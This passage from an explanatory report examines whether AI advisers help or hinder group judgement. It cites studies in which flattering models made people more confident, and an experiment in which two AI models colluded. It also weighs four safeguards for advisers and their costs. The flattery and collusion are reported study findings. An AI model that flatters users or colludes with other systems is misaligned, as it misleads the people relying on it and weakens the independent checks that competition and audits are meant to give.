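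Goldhaber, who hopes people could coordinate around trusted AI advice, lists this among the reasons for doubt. In the speculative fiction piece *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Gooen (2025) imagines AI helping people keep false beliefs indefinitely.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary model brought people's choices closer together even though it flattered them. This may be because it still gave them facts they hadn't considered. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues whose title says that flattering AI makes people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme.

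In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people also became more confident that they had chosen well, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. The added confidence may have been justified, but unearned confidence would be bad for a group. If flattering advisers made everyone equally sure, the least accurate members might stop adjusting their views towards those of the others.

### What each safeguard costs

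*AI for AI for Epistemics* recommends public evaluation, tools that outsiders can inspect, and builders whose incentives match the public good. The table compares four such safeguards. "Tested" means that someone has tried the safeguard on a related problem.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | What it costs | Tested or proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open methods | Hidden bias and unnoticed mistakes | Helps attackers study the system | In use at Community Notes; proposed for AI advisers |
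| Published track records | Misplaced trust in a confident adviser | Takes years on long-range questions | Tested for short-term forecasts; proposed for broader advice |
| Several competing providers | One owner or one shared error misleading everyone | May reward the provider that flatters most | Tested in simulated pricing; proposed for advisers |
| Independent audit | False claims about neutrality or privacy | Expensive, and auditors need access to secrets | Outsiders have tested models for flattery; access to confidential data is mostly a proposal |

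Competition helps only if the providers differ substantially. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two models of different sizes colluded almost as strongly as two identical ones, while a different kind of learning program largely prevented collusion. Different brands of adviser built on the same model might likewise make the same mistakes.

Auditors can test for flattery fairly cheaply, without access to a company's secrets. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* sent 54 other models from eight companies the same 60 opening messages, which covered 30 tasks from two opposing points of view each. On average, these models flattered users about as much as the ordinary model in the experiment. An auditor could repeat the test whenever a company updated its adviser and publish the results beside its forecasting record.

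Checking a confidential negotiation is harder, because the auditor has to see what the parties want to hide. Competition authorities could require access to any system that negotiates for rival firms. The firms would then have to trust the authorities with their secrets, and some harmless deals would probably fall through.

None of the four safeguards helps if people don't know a tool exists. A legislature could require ministries to declare their forecasting and advisory systems to a committee that can keep secrets. This is also only a proposal, and a government that wanted to misuse such a system would have reason to oppose the requirement.
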